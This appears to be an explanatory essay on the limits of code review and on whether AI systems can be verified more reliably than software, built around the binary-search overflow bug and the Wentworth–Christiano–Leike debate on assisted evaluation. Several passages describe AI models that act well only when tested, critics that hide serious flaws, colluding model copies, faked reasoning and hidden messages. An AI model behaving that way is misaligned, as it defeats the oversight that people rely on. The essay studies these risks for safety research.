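# The limits of human code review, and whether AI systems can be verified more reliably than software

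## What it means to review or verify a system

In code review, people read a program, or a proposed change to one, to look for faults. This is one of several ways to check whether software does what it should. Programmers also run their programs on trial inputs, search the code with automatic tools, and sometimes prove mathematical statements about it. They have checked widely used software in all these ways for decades, and serious faults have still reached users. Some of these faults are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to do harm.

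AI systems raise the problem in a different form, because their behaviour comes from training on data and nobody writes it line by line. People disagree about whether this makes them harder or easier to check than ordinary software. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each method of checking examines and what a clean result is evidence of.

### The methods of checking

| Method | What it examines | What a clean result supports |
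|---|---|---|
| Code review | People read the text of a program, or of a change to it | These readers noticed no fault |
| Audit | Specialists examine a system to a plan, usually for security | The specialists found no further fault within their scope and time |
| Testing | The program runs on chosen inputs | It gives the right results on those inputs |
| Fuzzing | The program runs automatically on huge numbers of generated inputs | None of those inputs caused a failure that the fuzzer could detect |
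| Static analysis | A tool searches the text without running it | The tool found no fault of the kinds it looks for |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof covers all runs of a model of the program | Every run of the model meets the specification |

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Marché and Filliâtre's *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL* gives one for binary search, a standard way of finding a value in a sorted list. If the program returns a position, that position must hold the value. If it returns −1 and the list was sorted, no position may hold the value. Most programs don't have a specification this complete, and their reviewers work from documentation and common sense.

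Unit tests check that code produces the expected outputs for given inputs, and property-based tests check that a known property holds (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*). Fuzzing generates inputs automatically and can run for a long time. Google's fuzzing service found a memory fault in FreeType, a font library on more than a billion devices, within hours of a change to the library's code.

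In *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, the software engineer Bertrand Meyer points out that a single failing test case proves a program wrong, but showing that it is correct requires an argument that covers every input. Testing every input is rarely possible. Even a program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ cases.

Four more terms describe how well a method works. Recall is the share of existing flaws that a reviewer or tool finds, and a false alarm is a report of a flaw that does not exist. A sound method never reports that a property holds when it does not. A complete method can confirm a property whenever it holds. Many everyday static analysis tools are neither sound nor complete, because their makers prefer speed and few false alarms.

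*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to establish. The verifier answers yes or no. If the answer is no, it typically supplies a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. If the answer is yes, some verifiers supply a proof, and each step can then be checked mechanically by a small program called a proof checker, such as the kernel of the proof assistant Lean.

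### One line of binary search

Binary search repeatedly halves the part of a sorted list that could contain the target. The program marks the ends of that part with two positions, lo and hi, and checks the entry midway between them, at position (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down. If that entry is too small, the program discards it and everything before it; if it is too large, the program discards it and everything after it. Searching a list of a billion entries takes about thirty such steps.

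The error occurs when the sum of lo and hi is too large to store. Many programs store an integer in 32 bits, which can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Suppose lo is 1.5 billion and hi is 2.0 billion. Both fit, as does their midpoint, 1.75 billion, but their sum, 3.5 billion, is too large. The machine in effect subtracts 2³², or 4,294,967,296, which leaves −794,967,296. The program halves this to get −397,483,648 and tries to read the list at that negative position. The engineer Joshua Bloch explains in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that Java stops with an error at this point, while in C the results are unpredictable.

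A reader approves the line because it is the ordinary formula for an average. Jon Bentley, who taught the algorithm in *Programming Pearls*, described the line as setting m to the average of l and u, rounded down, which is correct for ordinary numbers. To see the fault, a reader must know how many bits the variables have and how long the list may get, neither of which is in the line. Bloch writes that lists of a billion entries were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. The line therefore became faulty without any change for a reviewer to read. An engineer on Microsoft's developer blog describes a similar fault in a DOS game that averaged two memory addresses, which worked while machines had little memory but overflowed under Windows 95.

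Tests miss the overflow because people test a search by giving it lists, and the lists are short. The sum of lo and hi overflows only when a list has more than about 2³⁰ (1.07 billion) entries. A test that instead gave random pairs of 32-bit positions, with lo no greater than hi, directly to the midpoint formula would fail about half the time.

Even the test that accompanies Java's repair has this weakness. Buchholz (2006), in *Big.java*, notes that a proper test takes too much memory (the full version requests 25 gigabytes), so by default the program builds lists of only 1,071 entries, and the old, faulty line would pass. The file is still part of version 25 of OpenJDK, the open-source edition of Java. A fuzzer would have the same difficulty unless someone set it to generate enormous lists. A static analysis tool could catch the line if it had a rule about averaging two integers, or if it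 warned of every sum that might overflow, though the second approach would produce many false alarms.

A binary search can have a bug even when the proof of its correctness contains no error. For whole numbers with lo ≤ hi, adding lo to both sides gives 2lo ≤ lo + hi, and adding hi to both sides gives lo + hi ≤ 2hi. Halving these sums and rounding down shows that the midpoint lies between lo and hi, so the program never reads outside the list. The proof assumes that the program computes lo + hi exactly, but with 32-bit integers the sum can overflow.

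Modern verifiers let the user choose which kind of integer to reason about. Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, doesn't check for overflow by default. Gobra's *Overflow Checking* shows that with the check on, it flags the midpoint line, but reports no errors once the programmer writes lo + (hi − lo) / 2 instead. The result also depends on the assumed integer size. With a list length of 2³¹, Gobra reports an error if integers have 32 bits and none if they have 64. A user of Frama-C, a set of tools for checking C programs, wrote on its mailing list that a tutorial's binary search had passed verification under the "exact" integer model, in which nothing can overflow. Erkok's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch* models the midpoint with machine integers, and the solver finds a pair of values whose midpoint is negative.

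A proof also covers only the text given to the prover. Meyer worked from verified programs and warned readers that he might introduce errors when copying them into a blog. The version he calls correct begins its search at position 1 on his own site, but at position 0 in the copy in Communications of the ACM. His lists start at 1, so with a list of one entry, that copy reads a position that does not exist.

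### How the fault came to light

Bentley published his binary search, with a proof, in a December 1983 column and again in *Programming Pearls* in 1986. He opened the column by remarking that automated verification was still little more than talk. In a passage that Meyer quotes in *Communications of the ACM*, Bentley called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and listed word overflow among the errors that it did not exclude.

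As a new doctoral student, Bloch heard Bentley lecture on binary search, and later wrote the version in Java's standard library. It had the same fault, which remained for about nine years. *On computing the semi-sum of two integers* (Ruggieri, 2003) is a journal article about how to average two integers. On 11 May 2004, a user reported the Java fault to the database now kept by OpenJDK (2004). The user's program searched 1.1 billion entries for a value in the last place, and Java stopped at position −1,064,671,149. Calculating the midpoints shows that the first five are correct and the sixth overflows. The report included a fix that added one character, and pointed to similar calculations elsewhere in the library.

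The fault became widely known through Bloch's post of 2 June 2006. The language standard does not guarantee that the post's original fix for C will work. A reader at Nokia noticed this, and Bloch corrected the post in February 2008, but the corrected line has an extra closing bracket and would not compile. Python's library still had the faulty formula on 28 November 2011, when Voo (2011) reported it. Dickinson (2012) repaired it the following April in *Fix bisect.bisect overflow bug for large collections*, almost six years after Bloch's post.

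This history bears on the best-known claim made for code review, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The programmer Eric Raymond wrote this about the operating system Linux in *Release Early, Release Often*, and named it Linus's Law after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. The longer version, the eighth of Raymond's rules in *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, is about a large base of beta-testers and co-developers, so it covers people who run the program as well as people who read it. Raymond held that with enough of them, someone will quickly characterize almost every problem and someone will find the fix obvious. Torvalds added that finding a problem is harder than fixing it.

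The midpoint fault supports Torvalds's addition better than it supports the law. The fix was obvious to the person who reported the fault in 2004, but finding the fault had taken two decades from Bentley's column, even with a great many readers. By Bloch's account, Sun, the company behind Java, learned of it because it broke someone's program. In Python's case, a newcomer named Voo did find the fault by reading the code, but by then the pattern had been public for five years. This fault did little harm, and one fault cannot show how long serious flaws usually last, but it does show that many readers may all share the same assumption.

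### Written programs and learned weights

The code people write for a neural network is short and fairly ordinary. It multiplies the input by large tables of numbers, adds up the results, applies simple functions and repeats. What the network does depends mostly on the numbers in the tables, which are called weights. The weights typically start as random values, and a training procedure, not a developer, adjusts them little by little so that the network's outputs score better on examples or tasks. Large models have billions of weights or more.

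Reviewers can read the written code in an AI system like any other code, and it may contain a fault as plain as the midpoint error in binary search. The variable's name and the surrounding loop in binary search show what the programmer meant, so a reader can check the formula against that intention. The weights are much harder to review because a weight of, say, 0.0173 has no intended value to compare it with. A single weight is rarely right or wrong by itself, and an unwanted behaviour may depend on millions of them together.

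Usually there is no full specification either. Seshia and colleagues give the example of the part of a self-driving car that tells people from other objects. Developers can collect labeled pictures, but they have no formula that defines a person in terms of pixels. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, such as requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. That requirement is exact and can be stated without referring to the network. Proving that the car meets it requires a model of the traffic, and they think it may be impossible even to define all the variables that such a model would need.

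*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) suggests that perhaps the most salient difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI systems is that the correctness of ordinary software is defined for a fixed and known machine, while AI systems act in surroundings that their designers know only in part. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the published proofs of binary search left out a property of the machine even though the machine was well understood.

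Russell and colleagues write a guarantee in the general form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a guarantee can still behave badly if φ is false in the real world, as the assumption that integers are unlimited was for binary search. It can also behave badly if ψ is a poor requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Ordinary software has this problem too, but it is much easier to specify a sorted list than good conduct.

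### Three readings of "verified more reliably"

The question of whether people can verify AI systems more reliably than they can verify software has at least three readings, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

The question may be whether a serious flaw is less likely to survive all the checking in an AI system than in a comparable program. This is what matters to the people a flaw would hurt, but it is hard to measure because nobody can count the flaws that every method missed. For twenty years, anyone who judged Bentley's program by its known faults would have rated it very highly.

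The question may instead be about effort. Suppose an AI reviewer finds the same flaws in an hour that a specialist finds in a week. The same assurance then takes less time, but a flaw is as likely to go undetected as before unless somebody uses the time saved for more checking.

"More reliably" may also mean a firmer guarantee about a narrower property. A proof that the repaired midpoint stays between lo and hi for all non-negative 32-bit values leaves very little doubt about that step, but it does not show that the rest of the search is right. For a network that classifies pictures, the counterpart might be a proof that no slight change to one particular picture alters the label. Such a proof would cover more variations than anyone could test, but it would not show that the label was correct, and it would not apply to other pictures.

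## The view that software's record counts against verifying AI

One view is that people will verify AI systems less reliably than they have verified software, because they have often failed even with software. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious flaws survive for years in open code that experts have read.
2. Trained networks are harder to read than code.
3. The properties that people want of AI systems are vaguer than those they want of code.
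4. Therefore, checks on AI systems will miss more than checks on software do.

On this view, software should be easier to verify than AI. Programmers write code partly for other people to read, in languages with exact rules, and anyone can inspect open-source code. A reviewer who finds a fault can usually demonstrate it by running the program. If experts still miss serious flaws in software for years, there is little reason to expect them to do better with an AI system, which consists of billions of weights that nobody wrote.

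Some people who are hopeful about checking AI accept that human code review misses bugs. Jan Leike, who researches alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are not very good at finding all the bugs in code, which is why so much buggy code is in use. Leike thinks AI help can make the checking much easier.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is much less hopeful. He argues, without relying on software's record, that checking work is not, in general, easier than producing it. That would be a problem for any plan in which AI systems do the work and people check it.

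### P, NP and the halting example

The opposite view, that checking a solution is easier than finding one, is intuitive. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where a solver may have to try many candidates but anyone can check a finished grid by looking at its rows, columns and boxes.

Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question of whether a Sudoku puzzle of any size has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the reverse is false, which would mean that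 for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but cannot find one quickly.

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that this belief tells us little about work in general. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the lesson is only that checking is easier than making for problems that are easy to check. Everyday examples can have the same bias. Wei also writes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to build but very little time to verify that it works properly. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not whether a stranger could read the private messages.

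Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a program halts, or eventually stops. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can be a single instruction that prints a word. Deciding whether a given program halts can be very hard, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can do it correctly for all programs. One program mentioned in the discussion below Wentworth's post searches for a proof of a contradiction from the standard axioms of arithmetic. It halts only if the axioms are inconsistent, so deciding whether it halts requires deciding whether they are consistent.

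Several commenters thought the example unfair because it lets the maker pick one convenient program but requires the checker to handle every program anyone might write. Checking the maker's program alone would also be trivial, because a program with no loops or recursive calls always halts. Paul Christiano, whose more optimistic view Wentworth was disputing, added that a checker can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

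A commenter suggested semiprimes, which are products of two primes, as a better example. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it, which is very slow for large numbers. The difficulty of the check therefore depends on what the maker supplies. If the maker also provides the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that each is prime.

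Sometimes the maker has nothing like this to supply. Another commenter on Wentworth's post asked how anyone could verify that a plan does not contain a hidden message. Someone could prove that a message is there by pointing to it, but no part of the plan proves that there isn't one. The commenter compared this to co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate.

Unless someone can produce a formal proof, the best evidence that a program is secure is usually that people tried to break it and failed. Schneier (2016) writes in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that even after many smart people have spent many hours failing to break a cipher, nobody knows what a smarter person with more time would find.

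Wentworth himself gave this kind of explanation in the discussion. He wrote that checking becomes hard when the checker must cover all inputs, and harder still when an adversary looks for cases that will fool the checker. This supports the argument about AI better than the halting example does, because it needs no impossibility theorem and fits the software record, in which reviewers have to clear every line because an attacker needs only one flaw.

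### The contractor's code and the bad chair

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) applies the argument to delegation. He suggests that most of his disagreement with Christiano is about whether verifying solutions is generally easy. Christiano's defenders replied that he claims only that checking a solution is easier than making one, not that checking is easy.

In a comment under the post, Wentworth describes a case in which someone building an app pays a contractor to write part of it. The contractor sends back a large piece of C code, and the buyer wants to know whether it does what it should and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to answer both questions, but Wentworth expects that stating the requirements in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. He also expects that a security expert would distrust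 the verifier's assumptions.

Some programs are easier to specify than others. A specification for binary search is only a few lines long and is arguably easier to get right than the search itself. An app is harder to specify because it has to handle payments, passwords, lost connections and confused users, and its buyer may not know what it should do in many of these cases until they come up.

There is good reason to worry about a proof's assumptions. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks made public in 2018, exploit the way processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can recover secrets by timing later steps. A proof about the contractor's C code would not rule out these attacks if its model left out time and the processor. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits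 of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) recommends including both in the proofs, so the attacks can also be a reason to prove more.

Wentworth's other main example is the contents of his house. He thinks that if he picked an object at random, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in a way he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers do not avoid products because of faults they do not notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix those faults. In the comments, Wentworth gives the example of a chair and screen that hold the neck at a bad angle. The sitter adjusts without thinking, and when their neck hurts hours later, the cause is still not obvious.

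Commenters replied that people can easily check what they mainly want from an object. For example, someone who could never make a water bottle can tell whether one leaks. Wentworth agreed that this makes it easy to get other people to make things with the properties buyers can check, but he complained that those properties rarely include everything that matters. Another commenter had the opposite experience, and mostly found clever features that had gone unnoticed when he or she looked into popular products.

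Nobody in the discussion offered a count that would show which of these impressions is right. Wentworth called his claim very testable but said testing it would take a lot of work, since it would require in-depth research on many different objects. He also said the post was not meant to convince people of the claim. The household examples show how hidden faults could persist, but are weak evidence of how common such faults are.

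The comparison also overlooks that the app's buyer can ask the contractor for explanations and tests, and can refuse to pay for code that is too tangled to follow, whereas a manufacturer sells to thousands of people who never talk to its engineers. People who delegate work to an AI system are more like the app's buyer in this respect. They would still have to know what to ask for, and Wentworth doubts that they would.

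### Whether anyone looked

The premise that flaws survive expert reading assumes that experts read the faulty code. A commenter on Wentworth's post asked whether open source makes verification easier, since almost anyone can look and "presumably many do". If few people look, the record mainly shows neglect, and money or AI reviewers that do not get bored might fix much of the problem. But if people read the faulty lines and approved them, more readers of the same kind would help much less, and the record would count more strongly against verifying AI.

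People clearly read the binary search code and missed its midpoint fault, but other cases are less clear. ImperialViolet's *A shallow survey of formal methods for C code* (2014) mentions a bug that lasted for years in an implementation of ed25519, a digital signature method. The blog's author admits to making the same kind of mistake. Cryptographic code attracts unusually skilled readers, but we cannot tell from the bug's age how many of them had studied the faulty part.

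Even an audit may involve little reading. Howard (2019), in *Auditing Software Is Hard*, describes turning down a startup founder's offer of a spare-time job auditing almost 200,000 lines of code. The offer came on 14 November with a deadline of 10 December, so the job meant reading more than 7,000 lines a day, which Howard considered impossible. An auditor who accepted could have skimmed the code, and the startup could then have truthfully told its customers that a specialist had audited it.

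Figures on vulnerability lifetimes cannot separate these explanations, because a flaw gets older whether or not anyone reads the code. Experiments that give reviewers code with known flaws can separate them better, because the researchers know which flaws the reviewers had a chance to find. If AI reviewers find many serious flaws in old, widely used programs that specialists had examined closely, it will be hard to blame neglect alone.

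### Unreadable systems can still be tested

Networks are clearly harder to read than code, but this matters only to the extent that it makes them harder to verify. People rely on many things they cannot read or take apart, and learn about them through use. Developers can run a network on millions of inputs, restart it from exactly the same state as often as they like, and change its weights to see what happens. This lets them test AI systems more freely than, say, bridges or employees.

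Testing works well for faults that show up often, but it can miss a fault with a rare trigger. ImperialViolet notes that enough random tests might be expected to catch overflow and carry errors with 32-bit numbers, but that this is much less plausible with 64-bit numbers. If exactly one value triggers a fault, trying every 32-bit value at a billion tests per second takes about four seconds, while trying every 64-bit value takes about 585 years. A single paragraph typed into a chatbot contains far more than 64 bits. Ordinary programs have the same problem, but a reader can sometimes find the rare case in the program's text, whereas an AI model's weights contain no line that plainly states the trigger.

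Wentworth's worry about adversaries also applies here. An AI system might behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, in which case its developers would learn little from good results about how it behaves at other times. Ordinary software can also behave differently during tests, but normally only if a programmer has made it do so. To find out how much unreadability matters, researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether others can find it by testing the model or examining its internal workings. If they usually can, the premise is true but counts much less against verifying AI.

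### How vague the requirements are

Wentworth illustrates the vagueness of human wishes with the example of choosing a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he cannot write those values down. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was the best, Wentworth says, he could not check it even if every step followed, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. As a commenter pointed out, this has nothing to do with P and NP. Those classes are about how much computation an exactly stated problem takes, and nobody has stated the refrigerator problem exactly.

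Some requirements for AI are fairly exact, such as a rule that a system may never send data outside a company's network, and ordinary software can help enforce that rule. But Wentworth argues that people cannot safely hand over the work of aligning a system if even one property is both necessary for their survival and hard to verify. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations the way ours does.

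Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered in the comments that strategic deception covers many features, some of which people can verify. Xu thought that just selecting against the deception they could find would probably not make a powerful system safe, but that finding simple forms would still be useful. Developers who found them could study the more complicated forms, change how they train the system, or stop building such systems until they understood more.

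The difference between software and AI is also one of degree. Spectre and Meltdown showed that many people's idea of "no security holes", which sounds like an exact requirement, had left out timing. The history of formally verified software is relevant to this premise because it shows how often faults came from gaps in the specification. Proofs about neural networks are also relevant because they show which kinds of requirement researchers have been able to state precisely enough to prove.

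### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all three premises are true, checks on AI systems will not necessarily miss more, because the result also depends on how much effort goes into the checks and what methods people use. A developer might put far more effort into testing one model than anyone has put into reading a typical open-source library. Or it might rush the testing and release the model after a few weeks, much as the startup wanted to rush its audit.

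The conclusion is also hard to refute because no clean result can disprove the claim that a flaw is still hidden somewhere. Schneier observes that such claims tend to lead to more security measures, because it is easier to demand that all airline passengers take off their shoes than to show that they needn't. The same can happen with AI, since a critic can always ask for one more test. A fairer comparison would measure recall on flaws that researchers planted in both programs and AI systems, although planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

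## The view that checking is easier than making, especially with AI help

Christiano and Leike accept that people miss flaws in code, but they are more hopeful than Wentworth about checking AI. They think people can often check work they could not have done themselves, and that AI systems can help by pointing out faults for people to confirm.

### Easier does not mean easy

Christiano did not reply in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who shares the view that checking is easier than making, gave the clearest defence of it there.

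Shah thinks a refrigerator's hidden faults count against this view only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Suppose a thorough inspection takes 100 hours and building a better refrigerator takes 10,000. Checking would be a hundred times easier than making, but almost no buyer would do the inspection, so Wentworth could still be right that his house is full of hidden faults.

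Christiano had made the same point in 2022, in a comment on Wentworth's post about halting. He said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewing is easier only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error meant a death sentence.

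That reply supports the comparison but does not show that reviewers catch enough problems. Christiano answered that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud, not a very high one. This is plausible when people can repair the damage and stop using the system that caused it, but not when a single failure would be irreversible.

Some tasks are also at least as hard to check as to do. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence but testing it would take years. Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, can make checking easier. But somebody has to do that work, and a faulty program will pass tests that use only short lists, as happened with binary search.

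### Piles of sand and hidden tricks

Christiano answered the halting example with the simpler task of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. He can do this by making a twelve-inch pile. If somebody hands him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he needs very precise instruments, and perhaps some philosophy about what "tall" means, to tell whether it qualifies. But he can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a customer who receives a program that does not obviously halt can ask for one that does.

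Wentworth did not think this would work against an adversary, because a customer fooled by the adversary has no reason to send the program back. Christiano agreed that a programmer could hide a subtle trick in code that looks obviously right. But he strongly expected that someone else could point out the trick to him, and that he would then change his mind.

Christiano thought a correct report of a flaw removes most of the attacker's advantage, because the defender then has only one place to look. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had described it. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone explained them. In a separate discussion, a programmer who looked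 at the 2008 winners without an explanation had no idea what was going on.

Wentworth replied that people would mostly miss counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that a lawyer can correctly identify a hole in another's case and still not convince ordinary people. Another commenter answered that juries may also fail because they misunderstand their instructions or choose to ignore them.

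Christiano's best answer was that software offers a way to settle such disputes. If Alice says that a program is vulnerable and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can show that she is right by attacking the program. Many claims about AI systems have no such test, or none that anyone would want to run. For example, it would be unsafe to give a system the chance to seize power in order to confirm that it would.

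### Assisted evaluation

Leike applies the difference between finding and confirming a flaw to AI in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model wrote an entire codebase, people would struggle to evaluate it, because it might contain many subtle bugs. If a second model pointed out possible bugs, they would have a much easier time judging whether each one was real. Assisted evaluation of this kind has four steps:

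1. An AI system produces a piece of work.
2. A second system, the critic, reports a possible fault.
3. The critic gives evidence, such as an input that triggers the fault and the line that goes wrong.
4. A person checks the evidence and decides whether the fault is real.

Programmers working unaided took two decades to find that the midpoint line in binary search fails on very long lists. The critic might report this fault and give two positions whose midpoint comes out negative as evidence. A person could run the line with those values and see the negative number within a minute, even if they had never thought about the size of an integer.

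Leike wants such help because developers commonly train AI systems on human judgements of their answers. As the systems improve, they can take on harder tasks, but people's ability to judge the answers reliably does not improve at the same rate. At some point the training starts to reward answers that only look good.

To find out whether a critic helps, Leike proposes a randomized trial with planted flaws. Researchers take a real question and answer, then make a second version of the answer with a subtle flaw. Each evaluator sees only one version, with or without AI help, and has to find the flaw if there is one. In an early experiment of this kind, people who read AI-written critiques found more flaws in summaries. An audience member objected that an assistant might learn to recognize signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent.

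Leike also wants to repeat the process in levels. At level one, people judge tasks unaided. At level two, they get help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and at level three, from an assistant trained at level two. A codebase belongs to level two if people can confirm every bug that a critic might report. If demonstrating a bug takes a complicated test program, people may need another assistant to check that program for bugs.

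One difficulty is knowing which level a task belongs to. Leike worries that an AI system may understand this better than its trainers, recognize when they can't yet evaluate a task, and then do whatever it likes.

### How assisted evaluation can fail

A person can't judge a flaw that no critic reports. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and a critic has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even with a 99% chance per flaw, the critic has about an 18% chance of missing at least one.

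A commenter asked Christiano how repeatedly reporting and fixing problems could ever justify trust that none are left. The process ends when the critic has nothing more to report, which is good evidence only if the critic is known to find nearly all problems.

Critics can also report convincing flaws that don't exist. According to Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, independent researchers found that AI models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible vulnerabilities in correct code. A person can reject most of these by insisting on a working demonstration, but that takes time. SRLabs' *AI verification bottleneck* describes how automated systems produce plausible reports with little effort and leave software maintainers to check them. If a maintainer receives 100 reports, 10 of them real, and spends half an hour on each, finding each real flaw takes an average of five hours.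 That may still be faster than finding the flaws unaided, but a maintainer who runs out of time may start to accept or dismiss reports without checking them.

A critic may have the same blind spots as the system that did the work. If each overlooks 10% of possible faults, only 1% get past both when their oversights are unrelated, but the full 10% get through when they overlook exactly the same faults. Two models that learned programming from the same textbooks might both approve the midpoint line, as generations of human readers did.

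Leike's trial might not reveal this problem. He suggests that one model could plant the flaws and an equally capable model could learn to find them, so that the second model is capable of knowing about every flaw in the trial. But the trial would then contain only flaws that such a model can think of, and the second model's score would not measure how well it finds others.

The critic may also want bad work to pass, in which case it could report a few trivial faults and leave out the serious one. Setting critics against each other may help. A member of Leike's audience who often hears physicists make claims about quantum gravity that he can't follow said he learns more by getting two of them to argue. This works less well if the two have a common interest in misleading him, as copies of one AI system might.

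For some properties, people may be unable to judge even a good critique. A critic might say that a method for controlling AI will fail once systems become much more capable, and there may be no test case to check the claim. In a 2022 discussion of Leike's plan to have AI do alignment research, one commenter imagined 2²⁰⁰ proposals that look promising to a reviewer, of which only 2¹⁰⁰ would work. The chance that a randomly chosen promising proposal works would then be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or practically zero. The numbers were invented, but the example shows why looking promising could be very weak evidence.

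Wentworth made a similar argument, and Christiano objected that it would apply equally to proposals by people. Christiano thought that fooling a reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that good work quickly becomes the easier option as the evaluation gets longer and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth answered that human researchers can examine their own reasoning as well as the result, and that an AI might find it easier to fake a line of reasoning that people can follow than to use one.

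Leike argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, nobody could convince colleagues of a good idea until those colleagues had thought of it themselves. But people also convince each other of bad ideas. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Shah compares using AI for this research to hiring people more competent than oneself. Shah says one risk is hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it, and considers the risks more severe with AI.

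Some research is easier to evaluate than the rest. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and expresses hope that this work will help them automate more conceptual research.

### Accepting only checkable work

People can turn Christiano's request for a taller pile of sand into a rule they set before the work begins. A buyer who must judge any program that arrives has to tell every good program from every bad one. But a buyer who is free to reject some good programs only has to recognize certain kinds of good program, and can tell the programmer in advance what those look like. The buyer's method can then be sound without being complete, meaning that it accepts no bad programs but rejects some good ones.

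A simple way to guarantee that programs halt is to accept only those that have no recursive calls and a fixed maximum number of rounds for every loop. A computer can check this rule without running the programs. The rule excludes an ordinary binary search, which repeats until it finds the value or has nothing left to search. But a programmer can easily rewrite the search to stop after at most 32 rounds, which is enough for any list whose positions fit in 32 bits. Many websites similarly let users format comments in a simple notation instead of HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML is harmless.

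One commenter on Wentworth's post about Christiano described a less strict request for clearer work, in which a good code reviewer who can't follow something asks for an explanation or a simpler version. The commenter saw more danger in code that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about, but expected this to be rare with a good reviewer. A rule such as "accept only code that looks clear" does little about that danger, because an adversary can write code that looks clear and is wrong. Programmers can also write such code by mistake, as happened with the midpoint line.

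Rejecting good work wastes time and money, but Leike thinks this matters much less than accepting bad work, because developers can use more computing power to produce more candidates. This is true only if the checker almost never approves bad work. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is good, and the checker approves every good candidate and one bad candidate in 1,000. Out of 10,000 candidates, it approves the good one and about ten bad ones, so about 91% of the approved work is bad, and producing more candidates does not change that percentage.

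The larger drawback is that the rule may exclude the most useful work. A company can require an AI system to write simple programs with explanations and tests, and then run only the programs. It can't apply the same rule to the system itself, because a neural network with billions of weights is not a simple program. People may also want advice on questions such as economic policy, which Leike gives as an example of something society may have no good way to evaluate. A developer that insists on checkable work may also lose customers to competitors that don't.

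Leike agreed with an audience member that level two alone would get people very far, and he accepts that many tasks may be beyond every level. The hope is that people can check at least one good method for aligning AI systems, and that this method will also work on tasks they can't check. They would still have to judge, from the tasks they can check, whether it works on the others.

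## The view that proof should replace inspection, and the objections

Christiano and Leike want people to judge the work of AI systems with help from other AI systems. Some researchers would rather not depend on anyone's judgement, so they propose the strictest form of the rule of accepting only checkable work. An AI system's output would have no effect on the world until a simple program had checked a mathematical proof that the output is safe.

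The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this view in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). In the subtitle, they called the approach "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any task as well as a human expert). Both also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with Dalrymple, Skalse and others, which gave this family of proposals its name.

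### Why test results are not enough

As with ordinary software, testing an AI system can't show that no faults are left. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. An adversary may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were.

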